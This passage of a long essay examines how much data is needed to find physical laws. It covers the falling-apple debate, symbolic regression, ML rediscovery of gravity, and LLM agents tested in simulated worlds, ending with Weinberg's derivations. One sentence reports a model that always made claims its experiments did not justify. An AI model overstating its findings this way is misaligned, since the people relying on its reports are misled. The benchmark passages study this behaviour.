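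Krenn and colleagues obtained these results only in simulation, and Voyager is still a proposal. Their main comparison also leaves out thermal noise, the small random movements that heat causes in the mirrors and their coatings. When they calculated it for their simplified designs, those with very short light paths were too noisy, so they had to optimise the designs again with longer paths. The all-purpose design would still need better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. But they think most of the designs could fit into LIGO's existing sites without extreme changes, which would make them much cheaper to try than a new observatory.

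Krenn and colleagues simplified three of the AI's designs and explained how they work, in part through a known effect in which light pressure moves a mirror. The designs are less mysterious than Spektrum's article *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any longer") makes them sound.

Krenn and colleagues say their method needs a very large number of possible designs, a clear measure of success and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. The simulator has to contain the laws governing lasers and mirrors, which physicists know well, but not the laws of whatever the detector will observe. The method can therefore design instruments for studying matter that nobody understands. Mathematical power can increase the supply of data this way, although someone still has to build the instrument and wait for a signal.

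### Different limits in different fields

A view between the two extremes is that the bottleneck depends on the field. Amodei expects a messy mixture that varies by task, and Jones says that estimates have to go field by field. Smidt points out that branches of physics differ in their scale, their equipment and the evidence they demand, and that machine learning has therefore been more useful in some than in others. A laser experiment may fit on a table and take a day to rearrange. Particle physicists depend on a few enormous machines, and Lee (2026) reports in *The Large Hadron Collider Is Getting a Major Upgrade* that some were disappointed that the largest has not revealed new physics. The upgrade will give them many more collisions, but at nearly the same energy.

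The answer may also depend on the job. Missing data are most clearly a limit when physicists have to choose between laws. They matter less for working out consequences, except where starting conditions are unknown or chaos takes over. Finding laws is the most disputed case, because nobody knows how much a better mind could infer from what physicists have already measured. Several questions need evidence:

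- How much do ordinary observations reveal about the laws behind them? Yudkowsky and titotal disagree about this in the case of the falling apple.
- How much data have machines needed to find laws that physicists already knew, and do more capable machines need less?
- How many possible laws can consistency conditions rule out without a new measurement?
- Did Einstein have a method that a stronger mind could repeat, or did he depend on particular experimental results and some luck?
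- How often have experiments and observations revealed things that no theorist expected? Frequent surprises would count against relying on thought alone.
- What have theorists learned about quantum gravity from decades of work with almost no relevant data?
- Where physicists already know the basic equations, as they do for ordinary materials, can they predict what will happen, or do they usually find out in the laboratory first?
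- How often has a lack of theory or computing power held physics back while the necessary data were already available?

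## What three frames of a falling apple can show

Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple is about finding a law, and it is specific enough to check with arithmetic. If the video is what suggests general relativity, the frames must contain some evidence for it, and that evidence can be measured the same way physicists measure evidence when they choose between laws.

### One number from three positions

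Suppose a high-definition webcam takes 30 frames a second and has a view one metre wide. Each of its 1,920 columns of pixels covers about half a millimetre, which is a reasonable guess for the error in the apple's position in any one frame. An apple that starts from rest at the first frame falls about 2.2 centimetres by the third.

An apple moving at a steady speed would cover the same distance in both intervals. A falling apple covers more in the second. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the distances it has fallen in the three frames, the extra distance is

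(x₃ − x₂) − (x₂ − x₁) = g × (1/30 s)² ≈ 10.9 mm

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. The middle position counts twice, so the errors combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²) × 0.5 mm, or about 1.2 mm. The video therefore gives g to about 11 per cent.

Even this assumes that the mind knows the scale of the scene and the time between frames. Without them, it knows the acceleration only as about 21 pixels per frame per frame. But a clever analysis could locate the apple to within a fraction of a pixel, because hundreds of pixels lie along its edge. If that cut the error a hundredfold, the mind would know g to about 0.1 per cent.

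Three positions cannot show that the acceleration is constant, however precise they are. A parabola has three adjustable numbers (a starting height, a starting speed and an acceleration), so one always passes exactly through three points, whatever the apple did. A fourth frame allows a weak test. With half-millimetre errors, a change in acceleration of a fifth from one frame to the next would have an effect no larger than the typical error.

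### How much evidence the frames contain

Suppose two theories predict values that differ by Δ, and the measurement has a typical error of σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true theory is, on average,

½ × (Δ/σ)²

Dividing by 0.69 converts this to bits. For the choice between a steady speed and free fall, Δ is 10.9 mm and σ is 1.2 mm, which gives about 57 bits. That could overcome prior odds of a hundred million billion to one. A mind that did not know the value of g in advance would get several bits fewer, but after three frames it would still be practically certain that the apple was speeding up.

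Learning why the apple speeds up takes much finer measurements. A planet's gravity weakens with height, which distinguishes it from a force that is the same everywhere. *Relativistic Theory of the Falling Retroreflector Gravimeter* (Ashby, 2017) puts the decrease near the Earth's surface at about 3 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared for each metre of height, or 3 parts in 10 million of g.

The difference between Newton's theory and general relativity is smaller still. Dimopoulos, Graham and colleagues (2008), in *Testing General Relativity with Atom Interferometry*, calculate that the main relativistic correction to the Earth's pull is about 7 parts in 10 billion. An experimenter cannot detect it just by measuring g very precisely, because a slightly heavier Earth would have the same effect in Newton's theory. Only the way the correction changes with height would distinguish the two theories.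 That change is about one part in 10¹⁵ of g over ten metres, and about one part in 10¹⁶ over the metre or so in a webcam's view.

| Choice between theories | Difference as a share of g | Evidence from a measurement with an 11 per cent error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speed or free fall | 100 per cent | 57 bits |
| Uniform force or a planet's gravity, compared over one metre | 3 parts in 10 million | 6 × 10⁻¹² bits |
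| Newton or general relativity, if the Earth's mass and size are known exactly | 7 parts in 10 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits |
| Newton or general relativity, if they are not | about 1 part in 10¹⁶ | less than 10⁻³⁰ bits |

The second and fourth rows are generous, because all three positions are needed to determine the parabola, so none is left to measure a change with height. Even under the third row's assumption, collecting one bit of evidence for general relativity would take about 36 million billion three-frame clips, or more than 100 million years of video.

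### Why more frames help slowly

A longer fall helps a great deal at first, because the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. If the errors stayed at half a millimetre and were independent, the 14 frames of a one-metre fall would give g to about 0.17 per cent. After that, the mind has to average over repeated drops, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of drops. Reducing the error from 0.17 per cent to 7 parts in 10 billion would take about six trillion drops.

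Real videos give less precise results. Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo (2026), in *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?*, filmed ten two-metre drops of a ball at 120 frames a second, then discarded frames to imitate slower cameras. The standard deviation of g across the drops was 0.34 metres per second squared at 10 frames a second, 0.38 at 30 and 0.22 at 120. Going from 10 frames a second to 120 reduced the scatter by only about a third. At 30 frames a second, the scatter was nearly 4 per cent of g, more than fifty times what independent half-millimetre errors would produce over the same fall.

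They also filmed a pendulum on a half-metre string. The results hardly varied from one run to the next, but the average was about 1.2 per cent too high at every frame rate. An error of less than a centimetre in the length of the string could explain this, and extra frames would not remove it because it would be the same in all of them.

Physicists can measure g to about one part in a billion by repeatedly dropping a glass reflector in a vacuum and timing its fall with a laser. Ashby analysed 5,000 such drops, each with at least 1,000 time stamps. Even that much data could not determine how g changes with height, so he had to supply an estimate. He also found that allowing for the time light spends inside the glass changed the measured g by 7 parts in a billion, ten times the relativistic correction.

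### titotal's rebuttal

titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a detailed rebuttal of the apple claim in 2023. It takes aim at a strong version, in which three frames would make Newtonian gravity a leading theory, and one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. titotal admits that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the AI would invent the equations while playing with mathematics, but thinks the wording implies a deduction. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without having deduced anything.

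titotal grants that the mathematics would be no obstacle, and that a few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, for example, markings near its centre move further than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A mind could work out from this that it was looking at a solid object in three dimensions.

Three frames of a falling apple could not show that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped together fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. The fall also has other possible explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force, objects might carry some unseen property like electric charge, or they might accelerate whenever nothing holds them up. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body roughly 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with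 its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, counts heavily against such a body.

This last step is weaker than the rest. Formal versions of Ockham's razor judge simplicity by the length of the description, and a huge mass takes only a few more symbols to write down than a small one. A mind that could imagine a world outside the frame might well think of a planet. It might even guess the inverse-square law, since an influence that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space weakens with the square of the distance. But titotal is right that the video could not confirm either guess. A spaceship and a planet would produce videos that differ mainly in how g changes with height, and that difference provides almost no evidence.

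### The pull between two apples

To show how weak gravity is between everyday objects, titotal imagines two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives a force of

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

and dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's figure for the acceleration is 2 × 10⁻¹², apparently because the post leaves out the division by 0.1. The other figures based on it are wrong too. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not five days, and in the first ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, or roughly a dozen atoms' width, not one.

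The corrected effect is still far too small for a webcam to detect. During three frames, each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze exerts a force on an apple that titotal estimates at 0.02 newtons, which is about seven billion times the gravitational pull of the other apple. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two nearby apples could change the airflow between them in a way that looks like attraction.

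Experimenters can detect forces this weak with equipment that removes or controls everything else. Westphal, Hepach and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of Gravitational Coupling between Millimeter-Sized Masses*, measured the pull between two gold spheres of about 90 milligrams each. They hung one from a glass fibre in a vacuum, put a metal shield between the two to block electrical forces, and moved the other back and forth about once every 79 seconds so its pull varied at a known rhythm. Conditions were best between midnight and 5 a.m., when there was little traffic, and they made their main series of measurements over Christmas. A person standing 2.5 metres away would pull on the hanging sphere as hard as the other sphere did at its closest.

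Over 350 hours, they measured an acceleration of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. They estimated the possible error from known flaws in the set-up at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is slightly more than the entire effect one apple has on the other.

The best of titotal's arguments is that an experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest steady, whereas someone watching a video can only observe what happens in it. Dimopoulos and colleagues rely on the same advantage in their proposal to test general relativity with falling atoms. They would vary the atoms' launch speed, the time between laser pulses and the strength of the push each pulse gives, because the relativistic effects depend on these settings differently from most of the larger effects that would otherwise hide them.

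A bent blade of grass has the same problem, though Yudkowsky thought a single frame of one might be enough. The blade's shape depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness, so the picture would look the same if gravity were twice as strong and the grass twice as stiff. titotal notes that the stiffness comes from structures inside the plant's cells, which a webcam cannot capture.

titotal also illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced either law from those pictures. This does not prove that a real photograph is equally uninformative, but it does show that a scene can look right without obeying the laws in question. A superintelligence would also have to consider that its own world might be a simulation,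 whose makers would have little reason to include general relativity for the sake of one apple.

### Light, colour and living things

One reply from defenders of Yudkowsky's claim is that the fall is the least informative part of the video. Light reflects from the apple's skin, casts shadows and bends in drops of water, and the camera's lens spreads its colours slightly. A superintelligence might use these effects to work out the laws of electricity and magnetism, which describe light, then special relativity, then general relativity. This route is more promising than measuring the fall, and closer to the one Einstein took.

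A webcam discards most of the information in sunlight that would be needed to learn about atoms. For each pixel, it records only the amounts of red, green and blue light, each totalled over a broad band of wavelengths, so many different mixtures of light produce the same three numbers. Hydrogen in the Sun's outer layers absorbs a narrow line of red light, and this line helped physicists to understand atoms. In a band 100 nanometres wide, the line removes about 0.4 per cent of the light, which is roughly one step on a webcam's scale of 256 brightness levels and could equally be caused by a slightly darker apple.

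Special relativity also depends on how light travels. Light crosses a one-metre scene in about 3 billionths of a second, and a frame lasts ten million times longer. The video could suggest that light moves very fast and in straight lines, but it would not show that everyone measures the same speed for it.

Another reply is that the apple's existence is itself evidence about the laws of physics. Apples need stable atoms, complicated chemistry and a star that shines for billions of years, and most imaginable laws would presumably allow none of these. A mind with enough computing power could try out possible laws and keep those that lead to apples and to people who build webcams. titotal answers that a simulated apple needs none of this, but that seems to overlook that someone has to exist to write the simulation.

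But the argument is stronger for quantum mechanics than for general relativity. Atoms would collapse under the physics of Newton and Maxwell, so the existence of any solid object is a clue that other physics is involved. A star like the Sun, by contrast, would work almost as well under Newton's gravity, because the relativistic correction at its surface is only about 2 parts in a million. Nobody knows how to derive the existence of apples from candidate laws, either, because that would require solving equations that physicists struggle to solve for far simpler systems.

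### Raw bits and relevant bits

The simplest reply is that three uncompressed high-definition frames contain about 150 million bits, far more than it takes to write down the known laws of physics.

Most of those bits have nothing to do with the laws. Many are random noise from the camera's sensor, and others describe the apple's blemishes, the lighting and the wall behind it. Recording the apple's height to half a millimetre takes about 10 bits per frame, or 30 in all. About 20 of those record the starting conditions, which are the apple's initial position and speed. That leaves about 10 bits for its acceleration, and practically none for whether Newton or Einstein was right about the cause. titotal makes the same point by noting that in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera would be no more useful than a 1990s Game Boy camera.

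In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky says, correctly if we speak strictly, that a bit gives information about anything with which it has even the tiniest correlation. But the table shows how little information that can be. At 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits, the likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that the video would leave general relativity almost exactly as probable, compared with Newton's theory, as it was before.

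Solomonoff induction gives the same answer, because it favours shorter programs. The rule that unsupported objects accelerate downwards at a steady rate predicts the same pixels as general relativity with a shorter program, which does not have to include a planet.

People can sometimes find a short rule in unlabelled data quickly. In 2022, *Contest: An Alien Message* invited readers to work out what had produced a binary file. They had two weeks and, according to *Alien Message Contest Solution*, solved it in two days. One reader noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one, then tried simple combinations until a pattern appeared. Another was disappointed that the file used a trivial encoding, a standard computer format for numbers.

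The contest supports Yudkowsky's view that raw data can reveal more than one might expect. But the hidden rule generated the numbers in the file, which were precise enough for readers to recognise exact relationships between them. The webcam measures the apple's acceleration only to one part in nine, whereas general relativity changes it by less than one part in a billion.

### What survives of the claim

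A superintelligence could discover from three frames that the apple accelerates and, if it knew the scale and the frame rate, estimate the acceleration. With a few more frames, it could confirm that the acceleration is nearly constant. Galileo needed a long series of experiments with rolling balls to establish this, so the claim that humans use their observations inefficiently has some merit.

As Yudkowsky said, general relativity could also be "under direct consideration". He points out that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it. A superintelligence might explore that geometry out of mathematical interest and, after seeing something fall, notice that it could describe gravity. It might even find general relativity simpler than Newton's theory, particularly if it already knew special relativity. In that case the candidate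 law would come from mathematics, with the video providing little more than a reason to think about falling. A vast number of other theories would fit the frames equally well.

As a claim about finding laws, this holds if "consideration" means having the theory somewhere on a very long list. But three frames could not single the theory out, however good the reasoning, because they contain almost nothing that distinguishes it from its rivals.

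Pointing the webcam at the planets would help more than adding frames. If its field of view is 60 degrees wide, each pixel covers about two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. That is not much coarser than Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements, which Johannes Kepler used to work out the shapes of the planets' orbits. A webcam that watched the planets for several years could therefore give a superintelligence good evidence for Newton's law of gravity. Evidence for general relativity would be much harder to get, since the Sun bends passing starlight by at most 1.75 arcseconds, about a sixtieth of a pixel.

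## How much data machines have needed to find known laws

A webcam video of an apple contains almost nothing about general relativity. To see how much data a program needs when a law does leave a clear trace, researchers have given programs data from systems with known laws and checked whether the programs find those laws. The tests differ in how much data the program gets and how much the researchers tell it beforehand.

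### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression means searching for a formula that fits a table of numbers. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) recounts that Kepler, working by hand, made about 40 failed attempts over four years before he found that the orbit of Mars was an ellipse. A computer can try formulas much faster, but there are far too many to try them all. Udrescu and Tegmark estimated that finding one of their test formulas by trying every string of symbols in order of length would take 100 times the age of the universe.

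Their program, also called AI Feynman, therefore tries to simplify a problem before searching. For Newton's law of gravity, it started with a table that listed a force alongside nine variables: G, two masses and six coordinates. Because both sides of an equation must have the same units, the program could combine the nine variables into six pure numbers. It then fitted a neural network to the table and found that some of the coordinates mattered only through their differences, which removed two more variables. The remaining expression split into one factor for the masses and another for the positions, and the program solved each with a simple polynomial. The process took about 100 minutes.

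The program AI Feynman found all 100 of the equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for the best earlier program. Most of the equations needed only ten rows of data. The law of gravity needed a million rows, and the program failed if the force values contained errors much larger than one part in 100,000.

Ten rows is very little data, but the program knew in advance which quantities mattered and what their units were. In the gravity table, even G, which no experimenter can change, varied from row to row. The program also relied on the symmetries and simple structure that equations in physics tend to have. It solved only two-thirds of a set of more arbitrary formulas.

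*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a successor that can typically tolerate orders of magnitude more noise than the original. Other researchers have used AI Feynman, with extra assumptions built in, to recover the orbit of Mars from the tables Kepler published in 1627. But *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinates. For planetary orbits, that includes choosing whether to measure from the Earth or the Sun, and choosing the Sun was a large part of Copernicus's contribution.

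### Newton's law from one solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies in the real solar system (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). The data came from a NASA database at half-hour steps over 30 years and gave them about 16 million accelerations. They trained a neural network to predict the accelerations, then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the force the network had learned. After testing more than a hundred million formulas, the program selected Newton's inverse-square law.

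Lemos and colleagues had built in Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and his third, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They also assumed that the forces on a body add up, and designed the program and its training so that the law would be the same everywhere and in every direction. The program still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, and Lemos and colleagues say it could not have done so without such assumptions.

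The network also had to work out the masses, given only the Sun's, which set the scale. Its first estimates were wrong by 9.1 per cent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as the small moons Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid. A moon's own path is practically the same whatever its mass, so unless it noticeably pulls on something else, the data contain almost no information about its mass, and a better program would have the same problem.

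The NASA positions are also much cleaner than raw observations. NASA calculates them by fitting the known laws of gravity, including corrections from general relativity, to astronomers' measurements, so the data already obeyed the law that the program was looking for. The same applies to *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides* (2021), whose method assumes very little about the form of the force and learns it as a curve. The curve reproduces the slow turning of the planets' orbits, including Mercury's, which Newton's theory only partly explains. But fitting this effect with a curve does not produce a theory of curved space and time.

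### When noise hides the formula

Noise in real measurements can make the right formula impossible to identify. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated data from known formulas, added random errors and asked when anyone could recover the formula from the data alone. They scored each candidate by adding the length of the formula to the length of a list of the errors it leaves. A more complicated formula scores better only if it shortens the list of errors by more than the length it adds. When the noise is large, even the true formula leaves large errors, and a trivial answer such as "the value is constant" gets a better score.

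For large amounts of data, they estimate that this happens once the typical error exceeds

√( V × N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) )

where V is the variance of the true formula's own values, N is the number of measurements and k is the number of adjustable parameters in the formula. Δ is how much longer the true formula is than the trivial one, in units of about 1.44 bits.

For a formula with three parameters that is 29 bits longer than a constant, Δ is 20. With 1,000 measurements, the error limit is about 4.3 times the typical variation in the formula's values. With 100,000, it is about 40 times that variation. These figures are upper limits, because another wrong formula may beat the true one at a smaller error. In one test with 100 data points, the true formula always won when the typical error was small, began to lose on some data sets at an error of about 0.6, and lost on nearly all above 2.

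More intelligence cannot raise this limit, because beyond it a wrong formula would be more probable under Bayes' rule even if the program had the true one on its list. A better prior would help, since it makes Δ smaller. In the example, a prior that gave the true formula the same probability as a constant would raise the tolerable error from 4.3 to 8.5. Taking four times as many measurements would do about the same. A good prior helps more with longer laws, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's hopes, but in this example it saves less data than one might expect. Enough data can overcome any amount of noise if the errors are random and independent, but real instruments also have errors that repeat, like the wrong string length in the pendulum videos.

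### Good predictions without the right law

If noise is not a problem, a program with enough data might not need built-in laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its only input was the coordinates of the planets and their sun at successive times, and it learned to predict the next ones. It predicted the positions almost perfectly in solar systems that were not in its training data.

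Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law. They gave it some of the true forces as extra training and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. When they used symbolic regression to find the law behind its answers, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance. Symbolic regression gave Newton's law every time when applied to the answers of a comparison program that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

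This failure is partly due to the data. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its orbit and the network could hardly have learned the role of mass. That omission doesn't explain why the network also got the effect of distance wrong. But all ten million solar systems provided the same kind of evidence, orbits that Kepler's rules for ellipses can predict without using force. A network could therefore become very good at predicting these orbits without getting any closer to Newton's law of gravity.

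### Agents that choose their own experiments

Newton's law is already in language models' training text, so researchers who want to test whether the models can discover laws have to invent new ones. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds. Some have forces that fade unusually quickly with distance, and others have invisible particles or a force that periodically reverses. An AI agent chooses where to put test particles and how fast to launch them, receives their paths with 5 per cent noise, and repeats this for several rounds. To pass, it must predict new paths accurately and explain the law correctly in words.

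The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22 per cent on a single attempt, but its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed less than 1 per cent. GPT-5.5 had no more rounds of experiments than GPT-5.4, so this is good evidence that a more capable machine can find more laws with the same opportunity to collect data.

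The strongest agents still failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as three kinds of particle or an extra dimension of space. Wiemann and colleagues blame most of these failures on too little experimentation. One agent missed that a force changed over time because it had measured at too few moments.

They also ran a version in which the computer placed the particles at random. Both leading agents did worse with random placement than when they chose the positions themselves, while weaker models with freely downloadable weights did about equally well either way. Extra rounds kept helping Claude up to the maximum of 16. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds, apparently because it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust that law's parameters.

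Noise harmed the explanations more in some worlds than in others. In a world with only two particles, Claude's explanations became much worse once the noise passed 20 per cent. In a world with 26 particles, Claude still gave good explanations at 50 per cent noise, and its records show that it noticed the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect.

The agents in these worlds knew there was a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, told 12 models only to explore a simulated room containing balls and boxes. They had altered one law of physics in 14 of the 15 rooms. In one altered room, two balls rise into the air when they come close together. GPT-6-Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 7 of 42 runs, and the other 11 models never did both. Claude Opus 5 named the right law as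 often, but always made claims that its experiments did not justify.

When Yang and colleagues told Astra that laws might have changed and gave it a clue, its successes rose from 7 to 12. When they stopped it from building its own apparatus, such as pendulums and weighing platforms, its successes fell to 2. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, since Astra usually stopped after about 40. The numbers are small, but knowing what to look for and being able to build equipment both seem to have mattered more than extra turns.

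One of Astra's runs shows why the choice of experiment matters when two laws fit the data. A red ball and a blue ball collided twice, changing colour the first time and changing back the second. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue whenever anything hit it. No analysis of those two collisions could have shown which law was right. Astra then made two red balls collide, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

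### Models that know only the past

Invented worlds are small, and nobody knows how well success in them carries over to real physics. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing an AI on a real discovery by training it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that an AI that managed this would be AGI, meaning an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The test is somewhat easier than it sounds, because Einstein had already published some of his main ideas about gravity by 1911.

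Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried an earlier cutoff date, training a model on text from before 1900, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's. He then described to the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It failed most of the time, and often it only imitated the style of old physics books.

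These models are too weak for their failures to mean much. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists 3.3 billion parameters for a pre-1900 model by Hla and 13 billion for the largest historical model in its comparison. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that one model with a 1913 cutoff learned from 54 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and another family of historical models from 80 billion. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a modern family that includes a model of similar size, on about 15 trillion tokens. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's best by the same methods.

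A success would also be hard to interpret. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text dated before 1930, but Science and Technology Daily reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents are sometimes misdated, and a few pages from a later textbook could reveal the answer.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that any language model could pass. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by generalising from them and had to invent new premises. He thinks language models could derive the consequences of such premises but are "structurally incapable" of inventing them. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and Astra's success in the altered rooms counts against its strongest form. Astra noticed things nobody had pointed out, came up with explanations and tested them,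 though the laws it found were far simpler than Einstein's.

### What helped most

Built-in assumptions made the biggest difference. Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law from data on a single solar system, while Vafa and colleagues' transformer did not recover it from ten million. Vafa and colleagues attribute the contrast to the laws that Lemos and colleagues had built in. More data of the same kind helped much less, except in reducing the effect of random noise. Choosing their own experiments helped agents that could choose well, and it was essential when the existing data fitted two laws equally.

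But building in a law does not always mean replacing data with mathematics. Newton supported his third law with experiments on colliding pendulums, so a program that starts with it already benefits from those measurements. Symmetries, such as the assumption that a law is the same everywhere and in every direction, are better candidates for what a mathematician could supply without an experiment. Even these can be wrong, and some of the worlds that Wiemann and colleagues built do not obey them.

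## How far mathematical consistency fixes the laws

Lemos and colleagues built symmetries into their program, but it still had to learn from data how gravity depends on mass and distance. Particle theorists have found cases in which symmetry and consistency leave much less to be determined from data. One of these cases, which concerns gravity, is the strongest technical support for the idea that mathematics can help find laws and choose between them.

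In the early 1960s, the American physicist Steven Weinberg was lecturing at Berkeley and had to explain to students why the known theories take the form they do. As Rivat recounts in *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (2026), Weinberg thought the usual starting principles for electromagnetism and gravity looked poorly motivated to anyone who did not already know Maxwell's and Einstein's equations. He therefore looked for principles that were harder to avoid.

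### Adding one low-energy particle to a collision

In *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory*, Weinberg (1964) assumed that collisions obey special relativity and some general rules of quantum theory. He also assumed that the photon and the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, have no mass. Their spins, or built-in angular momenta, are 1 and 2 in standard units.

Quantum theory gives every possible collision an amplitude, a number whose squared size determines the probability. Take any collision, and suppose that it also produces one photon with almost no energy. The photon could come from the middle of the collision or from one of the particles on its way in or out. If particle i has momentum pᵢ and the photon has momentum q, emission on the way in or out contributes a term proportional to 1/(pᵢ·q). (Each momentum has four components, one for energy and three for directions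 in space, and the dot is relativity's way of multiplying them so that all observers get the same answer.) As q shrinks towards zero, this term grows without limit and swamps everything that happens in the middle. The amplitude with the photon is then the amplitude without it, multiplied by

Σ ± eᵢ (pᵢ·ε)/(pᵢ·q)

The sum runs over all the particles, with a plus sign for those going out and a minus sign for those coming in. The number eᵢ measures how strongly particle i emits low-energy photons, and ε describes the photon's polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates.

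A photon has only two independent polarisations, but ε has four components, so the description contains more than the photon does. Two observers in relative motion may describe the same photon with ε and with ε + αq, where α is some number. They have to agree on the probability. Replacing ε with ε + αq adds α(pᵢ·q)/(pᵢ·q), which is just α, to each fraction, so the whole sum changes by α × Σ ± eᵢ. It stays the same only if

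Σ ± eᵢ = 0

The sum of the eᵢ must therefore be the same before and after the collision. This is the conservation of electric charge, and Weinberg derived it without assuming anything about what happens during the collision.

For a graviton, the polarisation has two sets of components, so the momentum of each particle enters the top of the fraction twice. The same step now leaves one factor of momentum behind:

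Σ ± fᵢ pᵢ = 0

where fᵢ is the strength with which particle i emits low-energy gravitons. Momentum conservation already requires Σ ± pᵢ = 0. Suppose that two particles collide head-on with momenta p and −p and bounce off in a new direction with momenta p′ and −p′. Weinberg's condition becomes (f₁ − f₂)p = (f₁ − f₂)p′. Since p and p′ point in different directions, f₁ must equal f₂.

Gravitons therefore couple with the same strength f to every kind of particle. The momenta in the fraction make the force proportional to the particle's energy, which for a slow particle means its mass. Heavy and light objects then fall at the same rate, as Galileo found and as Einstein later assumed in his equivalence principle. In Newton's theory they do so only because gravitational and inertial mass happen to be equal, which the theory does not explain.

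With spin 3, two factors of momentum remain in the condition. For the same head-on collision, it then requires both g₁ = −g₂ and g₁E₁ = g₂E₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the new emission strengths and E₁ and E₂ are the particles' energies. Energies are positive, so both strengths must be zero. The same is true for higher spins. Bekaert, Boulanger and Sundell (2010), in *How higher-spin gravity surpasses the spin two barrier*, point out that massless particles of higher spin could still exist, but could not produce a long-range force. They also point out a loophole, since the theorem assumes flat spacetime. The Russian physicist Mikhail Vasiliev has written consistent equations for such particles in certain curved spacetimes.

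### From a spin-2 particle to general relativity

Equal coupling is only part of general relativity. To derive the rest, theorists start with a massless spin-2 field in flat space and let it act on matter. The field's source has to be energy and momentum, and the equations are consistent only if that source is conserved. But the field exchanges energy with the matter it acts on, so the energy of the matter alone is not conserved. Only the total energy of the matter and the field is conserved, which means the field's own energy must be part of its source.

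Adding the field's own energy to the equations changes them, and the added term carries energy too, which requires a further term, and so on without end. In *Gravity from self-interaction redux*, Deser (2009) defends a derivation he first published decades earlier. It uses a suitable choice of variables to make the series easy to sum, and the result is Einstein's equations. The initial flat background cannot be observed, because rulers and clocks respond only to its combination with the field.

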